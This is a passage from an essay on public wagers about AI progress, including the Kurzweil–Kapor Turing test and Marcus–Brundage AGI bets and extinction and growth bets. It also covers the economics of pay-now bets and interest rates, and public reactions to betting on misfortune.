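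The difficulty of this test is hard to judge from its rules. Suppose a computer is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random. At least two of the four candidates will always do at least as well as two of the others, so the computer has at least a one-half chance of being among them. Ties raise that chance to 9/16, or about 56%. If each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, a computer that passes on rank will also have convinced two judges, so its overall chance of passing is the same, and a perfect imitation of a person would fail a single trial about 44% of the time.

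The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine the results. If there are three independent trials, the perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee is supposed to work out the details, and its choice of how to combine the trials could decide the bet.

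Some of the wording has aged badly. The judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even externally. In 2002 this excluded cyborgs, but read literally today, it might exclude anyone who works with a chatbot. The two men can amend rules that turn out to be infeasible or unfair, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable.

The bet is still open in late 2026. Current models can hold a fluent conversation for hours, which was the hard part in 2002. When the organisers of a contest announced in 2014 that a chatbot had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil didn't claim victory. Forecasters have since moved towards him. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60% chance. By October, Metaculus forecasters gave him 85% on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete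 the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

Honesty remains an obstacle for the computer, which would have to invent a life history to pass. The rules allow every candidate to do this. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie to that extent, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. The commenter also recalled someone saying that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he won only because the AI wasn't "dumb enough" to seem human.

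The first argument seems too strong, because the person who calls for a session may supply any computer, and the rules don't stop them from adapting a model to play a character. But someone has to do that work and, except in the final session in 2029, pay for it. The second argument is harder to answer. Kurzweil and Kapor wanted to find out whether a machine could reach human-level intelligence, but a judge might now identify a machine because it answers too well, so even a careful procedure could measure the wrong thing.

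### Ten tasks and a panel

Marcus and Brundage rely much more on judgement. They took their tasks from challenges that Marcus had published earlier, leaving out those that needed a robot. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expertise, and four as a stretch for the most capable people alive. The table shortens each task and lists one thing about it that the terms leave open.

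| Task | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How to test whether a program knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | How many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| Write short biographies and obituaries good enough for the *New York Times* | Whether they are engaging, and which errors are obvious |
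| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | How many games to try |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom the briefs have to persuade |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | How hard to search for bugs |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, both fiction and non-fiction | Whether a book is good enough if it has won nothing |
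| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Whether a script is good enough if nobody has filmed it |
| Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize | Whether mathematics counts as science |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Which proofs to use |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must also involve "little or no human involvement". Ten separate systems would not count, although the terms allow some tailoring, and each task should require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They should also count a task that AI could do within these limits even if nobody has tried it, for example because it would not be profitable.

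Three of the ten tasks are to produce a great book, a great screenplay and a great discovery. Because AI must complete eight tasks, it has to do at least one of these three even if it completes the other seven. One reader noted that few people can do any of them, and that success at them would show much more than the reader expected of AGI. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AGI arrives in time.

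Around the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". On 2 September 2026, he put the number at "approximately zero" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). The panel doesn't have to agree, since he is one of the two bettors. He was also counting what AI has solved, while the terms concern what it could do within the budget. The evidence for some tasks is stronger than his count suggests.

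Proof checking is the best example. The two men made this task easier after Litt, the mathematician who bet against Besiroglu, raised concerns about it. The judges would now choose 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that build on existing libraries of formal proofs, and AI would have to formalise all 20. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified. Finding a new proof and formalising it is in most ways harder than formalising one that a person has already written, so AI clearly has the ability this task requires.

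Requiring a perfect score could still cause trouble. If a system converts each paper successfully with probability *r*, it converts all 20 with probability *r*²⁰. That is 36% when *r* is 95%, and *r* has to be about 97% for an even chance. A Manifold question about the same task uses a threshold of 75% of the mathematics proofs posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2029, which covers a much wider range of papers but allows for some failures.

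The record on video games is more mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic's model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June 2026, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, had needed months to finish *Pokémon Red*. But both games are decades old, and many guides to them are online. In *Slay the Spire 2*, which is recent, agents using software built specially for that game won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Winning at the lowest difficulty looks like mastering the basics, but the judges will have to decide whether it shows an ability to learn "almost any" game.

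For films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, the argument is about errors. Models can produce a plausible summary or brief in minutes, but the terms require them to do it reliably and without inventing anything, so one good example proves little. Marcus's main complaint in September was that machines still make things up. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, which is two years after this bet ends. The judges could remove most of the doubt by choosing works newer than the models, setting a few hundred questions and counting mistakes, but they would first need to agree on how many mistakes a careful person makes.

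Programs of 10,000 lines are no longer unusual for AI, so the difficult term is "bug-free". In October 2026 AI Forecast Ledger quoted a report of a study in which human review used up the time that coding agents saved. Code that people still have to check is hard to call reliably bug-free, though few human programmers could meet that standard over 10,000 lines.

AI seems furthest from the threshold in writing. Planned Obsolescence, whose author had generally been surprised by how fast AI was advancing, called AI agents' writing poor. Several people doubted that the agents could even explain their own mathematical discoveries well enough for a journal. The same review found that AI clearly could not yet make a text adventure as good as one of the best that people have written.

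If AI fails at the books and the screenplays, Brundage needs everything else, including the scientific discovery. Mathematics is now his best hope for that discovery. In July 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as one of a series of such results. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one mathematician compared this to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

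A sceptical judge could still reject it on several grounds. There is no Nobel prize for mathematics, and a result can be difficult without being "paradigm-shifting". Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports mathematicians saying that they weren't learning much from the solution. The degree of human involvement is also in dispute. According to The Week's *Proof* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge accuse OpenAI of taking their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

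Lack of understanding might be temporary. When OpenAI released hundreds of further results in October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for them. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would do all sorts of new things with them. If he is right, a discovery made in 2026 may not look paradigm-shifting until after the panel has voted.

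Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, wrote that the October system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever trick with no generality outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. The complaint is fair, and the lack of disclosure is a serious problem for the bet. The judges are supposed to consider how general a system is and what each task costs, which they can't do if the developer keeps the method and budget secret.

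So Brundage could plausibly reach seven tasks by the end of 2027, and the result would then depend on whether the judges count a theorem as Nobel-worthy science. The broad terms leave the difficulty of defining AGI to these judges, whom the announcement doesn't name. Nature describes a test from June 2026 in which mathematicians graded AI systems' answers to research-level questions that had not appeared in the training data. If the judges commissioned a similar test for each task and published the pass marks before seeing the results, they would be much harder to accuse of favouring one side.

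### A checklist for terms

These bets suggest some things to write down, or at least to discuss, before anyone agrees to stake money.

- Name the source of the data and ask who controls it. The Tesla milestone required a document from Tesla itself, with an error rate that included mistakes a human driver had prevented. Tesla could have met the standard without ever publishing the figure. A bet on economic growth from August 2026 does better on its inflation adjustment, for which it names a specific government series.

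- Look at the measure before agreeing to it. Barnett would have saved himself $500 or so by reading some of the problems in MATH and extending a few trends to the deadline. Each side should also describe a future in which it would deserve to win and check that the terms would say so.

- Give the event one deadline and the decision another. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and uses a Metaculus question as its test. Borrowing a public question saves work, but its moderators might recognise an event only years after it happened. The terms should specify which date counts.

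- Go through the edge cases. One person who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet asked to cancel it if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the person who had proposed the clause wasn't sure.

- Ask whether either party can influence the outcome. Someone who works at an AI company may be able to delay an announcement or choose which tests to publish. Kurzweil may pick the computer for a Turing test, which does little harm because he still has to convince independent judges.

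- Choose the judge early, and choose someone with nothing to gain. For disputes about the dishwashing robot, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to ask the lead author of the work whether it met their terms, and few inventors would say no. The person running Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* had a better idea. Since the question would need a judgement about "general consensus", they promised not to bet on it.

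- Decide what happens if the measure or the judge disappears. Remmelt and Abramovitch specified that Nvidia's data centre revenue would still count if the company renamed the category. Barnett noticed that he might win by accident if researchers stopped publishing scores on his benchmarks. Even an institution built to last is no guarantee: Gwern has suggested winding down Long Bets, which has a Turing test to run in 2029.

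## Betting on extinction or explosive growth

A person who expects AI to wipe out humanity can't gain from an ordinary bet on extinction, whatever the odds, because nobody would be left to judge the bet, pay it or collect the winnings. For example, someone who is 90% sure of extinction and stakes $100 against $100,000 will lose $100 if humanity survives and gain nothing if it doesn't.

Explosive growth causes a milder problem. Suppose AI made the winner of a bet ten times richer. If they value money logarithmically, a $1,000 prize would then be worth only as much to them as $100 is now. Adjusting the prize for inflation wouldn't solve this, because the winner would still be richer.

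In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox describes a way around the growth problem. He and the economist Robin Hanson bet on whether the first AGI to dominate humans will be based on emulations of human brains. The loser will owe the value, at settlement, of $3,000 invested in a fund of large American companies when they made the bet. If the fund and the winner's wealth both grow tenfold, the prize will still be the same share of that wealth. For extinction, Hanson had suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter. The ticket price should rise as people become more afraid. Fox points out that this covers only catastrophes in which a shelter would help and ticket holders have time to reach it.

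### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum later if the world survives. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this on Overcoming Bias in 2007. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2030 would pay an ounce of gold a year, from 2010 to 2020, to someone who expected it to become worthless in 2020. If gold still had value after that, the second person would pay back two ounces a year for the next ten years. Hanson objected that such bets would only reproduce ordinary interest rates, which combine people's beliefs about repayment with their preference for having money sooner. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note to his post.

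The objection is easier to see with a formula. Suppose the sceptic pays *A* now, and the pessimist repays *B*, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years if there has been no catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe and *r* the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow. The pessimist breaks even when

*A* = (1 − *p*)*B* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

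and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *B*

A pessimist expects to gain from the bet if their credence in catastrophe is above this break-even probability. The sceptic expects to gain if theirs is below the break-even probability calculated from the rate they could earn elsewhere.

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. If any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, Caplan wins. With 13 years to run and an interest rate of 2%, the break-even chance of catastrophe is

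1 − 100 × 1.02¹³ / 200 ≈ 0.35

At an interest rate of 5.5%, the probability of extinction implied by the bet is about zero. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without betting. If Yudkowsky would otherwise have had to borrow at 10%, the deal would have suited him even if he were certain the world would survive. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

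Sumner's answer was that two well-known people were putting their predictions on record. But Yudkowsky's motive makes even his prediction hard to infer from the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's talent for winning bets to keep the world in existence, and he stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view. Inferring from the terms that he put the chance of doom at 35% or more would mean ignoring both this explanation and the unknown interest rate at which he could borrow.

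The sceptic also has to trust a debtor who may not expect the repayment date to arrive. The economist Garett Jones, who called such a deal an "uninsurance policy" on Econlib in 2012, thought this was the main obstacle. He suggested that someone who receives $1 today should promise $2 in twelve years (about 6% a year) if they can offer collateral, and perhaps $4 (about 12% a year) if they can't. But collateral can defeat the purpose, because a pessimist who receives $100 and locks away $200 to guarantee repayment has $100 less to spend before the predicted extinction.

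### Greg Colbourn's bets

A larger bet followed in 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) explains that he had become sceptical of work on existential risk and wanted to give more to animal welfare. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was no more than five years away and had a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation. The payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

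The table gives the break-even chance of catastrophe for both bets at three real interest rates.

| Real interest rate | Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | Grilo–Colbourn, 3.67 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | about 0 | 39% |
| 10% | below 0 | 29% |

Interest has less time to accumulate in the shorter bet, so its terms are better evidence of what the bettors believe. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year and worried more about whether Colbourn would pay. He assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected about 90%.

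Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. He had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him, and loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year. Even after adjusting for inflation, that rate lowers the break-even chance to roughly a third, so by his own figures he made a good bet. One reader argued he could have done better by borrowing €10,000 elsewhere and repaying about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to signal how serious he was, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double the amount in 2028.

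Given that last reason, the bet sets no lower limit on his credence in extinction. If a euro does more than twice as much good now as in 2028, receiving €10,000 and repaying €20,000 is worthwhile even if survival is certain. But only someone who thinks AI is dangerous would value the campaign so highly. The bet is therefore good evidence that Colbourn fears AI, but much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is by the end of 2027.

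In 2026 Colbourn also accepted a bet with Caplan, who paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) notes that he will double his money in less than four years instead of about 13. At 2% interest, the break-even chance of extinction is about 46%. Caplan writes that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. He adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously.

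He is partly right about the borrowing. The formula implies that someone who puts the chance of extinction within 13 years at 35%, and would otherwise be content to borrow at 2%, should be willing to borrow at up to 5.5%. If they can get a cheap mortgage, they have a reason to borrow somewhat more than their neighbours. That doesn't justify borrowing massively, because they still think they will probably have to repay, and large losses do disproportionate harm. They may also care more about preventing the catastrophe than about spending before it. Unusual spending wouldn't be strong evidence that someone expects extinction, since, as Fox observes, most people who fail to save for retirement are improvident.

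Refusing Caplan's bet shows even less. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 would expect to repay an average of $450 in return for Caplan's $250. Anyone with that view should decline the bet, even if they think AI is the most serious danger in the world.

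One of Caplan's readers had already made a bet with Yudkowsky about the danger that didn't depend on its date. In 2008 the reader paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world is not destroyed. The reader can win only if the world survives, so both of them could still be alive to settle the bet. The bet also comes closer to their real disagreement, which is about what such an AI would do.

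### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet on explosive growth, and five people agreed on terms within two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), hosted on Moll's website, sets out three separate bets at 4:1. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The side that expects fast growth has $60,000 at risk and the other side has $240,000, so both break even if the probability of explosive growth is 20%.

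MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 80 in a recession and recovered to 95 a year later, the 19% growth wouldn't count, because GDP per person would still be below its earlier peak. Several years of ordinary growth wouldn't count either, because GDP per person must also be at least 15% higher than it was one year earlier.

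The five also agreed to count only humans in the population. If official statistics included AI systems as people, output could double while output per "person" stayed the same. They use the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for output, so nobody has to judge whether the economy feels transformed. If a published figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions can't change the result. If the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide the bet.

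Official data can miss some of what AI produces, so Caplan did not rely on it alone in his bet with Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Caplan will judge the bet himself and has promised to count "weird" production that official figures leave out, such as AIs building things in outer space for their own purposes. This measure is closer to Karnofsky's actual claim, but he has to trust his opponent to apply it. The 2026 bet kept judgement to a minimum, which seems sensible with $300,000 at stake.

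The terms adjust the payments for inflation but not for the winner's wealth. This matters less than it might, because settlement comes as soon as there is a qualifying quarter, when the explosion may have only just begun. If the winner is 15% richer by then and values money logarithmically, a dollar is worth 87% as much to them as it was before, and the credence they need to break even rises from 20% to about 22%. If they are twice as rich, it rises to one third. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so his calculation depends on how much good such a charity could still do.

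A person who expects AI to become extremely capable could reasonably refuse this bet. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts, who disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy and less about how fast AI will progress. Someone might expect AGI by 2030 but also expect regulation, energy shortages or slow adoption to keep growth below 15% until 2034. Someone who has publicly predicted such growth within a few years would find it harder to explain refusing, since they could still enjoy the winnings.

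### The challenge to trade

Tyler Cowen thinks people with extreme views about AI should test them on financial markets, where nobody has to find an opponent or trust one to pay. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he asks why people who expect disaster aren't *short* the market, or positioned to profit if prices fall. Some told him that the end would come as a complete surprise. He replied that this meant predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would persuade any more investors.

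Cowen made the challenge more specific in August 2026, in reply to Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw a real risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought that shorting the market would lose money if AI went well and be pointless if it went badly. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen proposed spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" put options and keeping the rest of one's portfolio in ordinary investments. A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. In the options Cowen proposed, that price is far below the current one, so they are cheap but worthless unless the market falls steeply.

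Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble in which the owner could sell the options at a profit. Whether they are worth buying depends on how often that would happen. Suppose a year's options cost $5,000 and would pay $100,000 in a severe crash, so they break even if the chance of a crash is 5%. Suppose also that a buyer puts the ordinary chance of a crash at 4% a year and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% over ten years, or about 3.5% a year. If half of those catastrophes would cause a crash first, the total chance of a crash is nearly 6%, and the options are worth buying. If only one in ten would, the total is about 4.4%, which is below the break-even point.

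So declining to buy such options may just mean that someone expects little warning. Cowen finds this absurd, and in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) he asks how people who see the danger coming can think that nobody else will notice as the evidence grows. That is hard to answer for anyone who expects public alarm to increase, but alarmed investors needn't sell. Someone who comes to believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and will otherwise be hugely profitable, may keep their shares because only the profitable futures affect what they can spend. Share prices could therefore keep rising while fear spreads.

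Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety has mostly been optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He argues that, as investors, they agree with AI optimists, and their real opponents are people who call AI a bubble. Cowen dismisses such holdings as evidence because they can earn normal returns even if their owner is completely wrong. That objection is fair for ordinary shares but less fair for another trade Yglesias mentions, buying options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. These options lose everything if growth is merely normal, so buying them tests a belief in rapid progress, though it can't test the belief in extinction that Cowen wants to challenge.

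### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Interest rates could show that people expect either extinction or explosive growth, an argument Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made in a forum post in January 2023. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and none if they expect to be dead soon. Either way, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract money. Share prices are a poorer guide because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth could raise or lower their price.

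Economists often summarise the idea in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. With no risk of extinction, growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, would raise it to 31%.

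Actual rates are far lower. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin gives the American 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thinks it would be much higher if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco. In their original post, Chow and colleagues suggested that rates were low either because transformative AI is unlikely for decades or because markets are badly wrong.

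A third possibility is that investors think transformative AI is fairly likely but far from certain. A 30-year bond is a pay-now bet on a huge scale, since the lender pays today and the money is useful only if the world survives and the lender still needs it. Suppose the real rate would be 2% if nobody expected AI to cause extinction or an explosion of wealth. If money would be worthless after either, the pay-now formula gives

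1 − (1.02 / 1.0275)³⁰ ≈ 0.20

A rate of 2.75% is consistent with a 20% chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years. If the rate would have been 2.5% without that prospect, the chance drops to 7%. Nobody knows that baseline rate, so Hanson's 2007 objection applies here too. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation, but they can't show that investors rule it out.

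The recent record makes interest rates even harder to interpret. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, note that many estimates of the long-run real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Yet their own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks, mainly when forecasters on Metaculus took the release as a sign of faster progress.

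The simple theory predicts the opposite. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or of extreme outcomes. AI may enrich wealthy people who save a lot and want safe assets, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more to afford them.

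In a 2021 Econlib post unrelated to AI, Caplan had already answered the general demand that people trade on their forecasts. If he predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%, he may have no reason to buy shares, because their prices may already reflect that forecast. To profit from a market, he would also need to understand the many other things that move it. To win a direct bet, he only needs to be right about one fact that his opponent is wrong about. A commenter objected that someone who merely agrees with the market has no special insight, and that winning such bets only means finding people who are mistaken. But a public bet is usually meant to settle which of two people is right, and one of them can be right without knowing more than the market does.

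His argument is even stronger for AI. Someone who foresaw the rapid progress of 2023 to 2025 and bet on higher long-term interest rates around each major release would generally have lost money. MacAskill's bet with Moll avoids this problem because he wins if output per person grows fast enough by 2033, whatever happens to bonds in the meantime.

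## Offering the bet in public and how people react

Moll found opponents for his growth bet within two days. Others who have offered public bets have met disapproval, ridicule or silence. Onlookers may admire a challenger for risking money on a belief, but they may also suspect vanity, bias or a wish for something terrible to happen.

### A newspaper's objection

Nate Silver's offer to bet on the 2012 election divided people who agreed about the election. Silver wrote FiveThirtyEight, a blog on election statistics that the *New York Times* published. Late in the campaign, his model gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. Joe Scarborough, a television host who considered the race 50–50, called Silver a partisan "joke". According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver offered to bet Scarborough $1,000 on Obama and later raised the amount to $2,000,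 with the money going to the American Red Cross.

Margaret Sullivan, the public editor of the *Times*, thought Silver's argument against Scarborough was "quite accurate". She still considered a bet inappropriate for a *Times* journalist, and the public saw Silver as one although he wasn't on the regular staff. Marginal Revolution quotes her as writing that Silver had gained credibility from the paper and had lost "the right to act like a free agent" in return. She also thought the offer would help critics who wanted to portray him as partisan. Philip Corbett, the standards editor, didn't want betting to become newsroom practice, but he thought Silver's position as a blogger partly excused him.

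Alex Tabarrok replied to Sullivan that a bet is a tax on bullshit, and complained that she treated betting as unseemly without arguing against it. He reasoned that a bet costs a bluffer more than a sincere person, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Under Silver's offer, the loser would pay $2,000 and the winner would keep nothing. When Silver raised the stake, his model put Obama's chance of winning at 80.9%. Silver expected to pay 19.1% of $2,000, or $382, if he believed that figure, and $1,000 if he secretly thought the race was a toss-up. The tax on exaggerating was the difference, $618, which isn't much for a nationally known forecaster.

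Sending the money to a single charity weakened the signal further. The Red Cross would receive $2,000 whoever won, so the bet only decided who paid. Suppose someone values a dollar given to the Red Cross at *b* dollars of their own money, and has credence *p* in winning. They should accept if

*p* > 1 − *b*

At *b* = 0.5, any credence above 50% is enough to justify taking the bet. Someone who values the donation as much as their own money could take either side without having a view about the election.

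The conflict of interest that worried Sullivan also looks small beside the one Silver already had, since a Romney victory would have hurt his reputation whether or not he had bet. But readers can't easily tell how much a stake matters to a journalist, and it is simpler for a newspaper to discourage all such bets than to examine each one. Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, thought Sullivan was "way off base", while CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) said she was probably right on the narrow point but called the affair a tempest in a teapot. Discouraging bets seems sensible as a general rule for reporters, but it fits less well with Silver's job, which was to publish probabilities and defend them.

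### A market that closed before it opened

In 2003 a moral objection to betting ended a government research programme overnight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for work on prediction markets, including one called the Policy Analysis Market. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on it, gives its history in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The team planned to cover eight countries in the Middle East, and traders would predict each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, as well as American military activity and financial involvement there. Traders would also have been able to bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in neighbouring countries.

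The team had only $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. It planned to start with a hundred testers and give each of them $100.

On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) reports that Wyden called it grotesque and "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". He told MSNBC (2003) that trading corn futures, by contrast, was "morally fine". Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, recount that newspapers joined in the next day and that the Pentagon cancelled the project that same day. Hanson says that nobody from Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were true, or whether it could drop the most offensive parts.

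Hanson says it is false that the team planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. But two of the senators' examples, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, came from the project's website. The president of the company building the market had included them as colourful illustrations on a sample screen, which appeared faintly in the site's background. The team also planned to let traders predict Western casualties from terrorism. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), a press release from Wyden's office, listed both events, added the overthrow of the King of Jordan, and stressed that bidders would have profited if such things happened.

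Hanson defended the programme by arguing that intelligence agencies already buy information from unsavoury people, which is morally worse than asking traders for a price. That is a reasonable answer to someone comparing ways to gather intelligence, but Wyden's moral objection was to profiting from an atrocity, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't have removed it. He also objected to the programme's cost, which he put at $8 million.

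### Do people who bet on harm want it?

The psychologists Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman tested this reaction in *Benefiting From Misfortune* (2012). They begin with Greg Lippmann of Deutsche Bank, who recommended trades that would make money if homeowners stopped repaying their loans. His bets did not cause the mortgage crisis and were not meant to. Standard theories of blame require someone to have caused or intended harm, so they don't explain why the public condemned people like him. The researchers suspected that people blame a bettor for taking on a wicked desire, because someone who will profit from a disaster has a reason to hope for it.

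In their first experiment, 97 people recruited online read about Mr Green, a fund manager who bought "catastrophe bonds". Some read that the bonds would pay if an earthquake struck a particular poor country, and that one did. The others read that the bonds would pay if no earthquake struck, and that none did. Participants rated how wrong Mr Green's action was and how much blame he deserved, from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.33 when he profited from an earthquake and 2.35 when he profited because there wasn't one.

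The second experiment, with 200 participants, tested whether people who read about a disaster just want somebody to blame. It described an investor who bet either that a company's shares would fall or that they would rise. Participants blamed him more for betting on a fall (3.68 against 2.55). Whether the shares actually fell made no difference, so people disapproved even when the bet failed and nobody was harmed.

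The third experiment is the most useful for anyone thinking of betting on a bad outcome. Another 116 people read about bonds that depended on a hurricane. In half the versions, Mr Green's firm had other investments in the country that would lose value if the bonds paid out, so the firm would break even either way. Participants also rated how much he wanted a hurricane.

| When the bonds pay | Firm's overall profit | Perceived wish for a hurricane | Blame |
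|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Depends on the hurricane | 7.35 | 4.78 |
| No hurricane | Depends on the hurricane | 1.20 | 2.76 |
| Hurricane | Same either way | 2.72 | 2.26 |
| No hurricane | Same either way | 2.92 | 2.45 |

The extra blame disappeared when the bonds only protected the firm against another loss. The wish that participants attributed to Mr Green statistically accounted for the difference in blame. Their answers about whether he could influence the weather did not vary between versions. In a fourth experiment, 145 people blamed him more for buying disaster bonds (4.58) than for selling them the next day (3.35, about the same as for someone trading the harmless kind).

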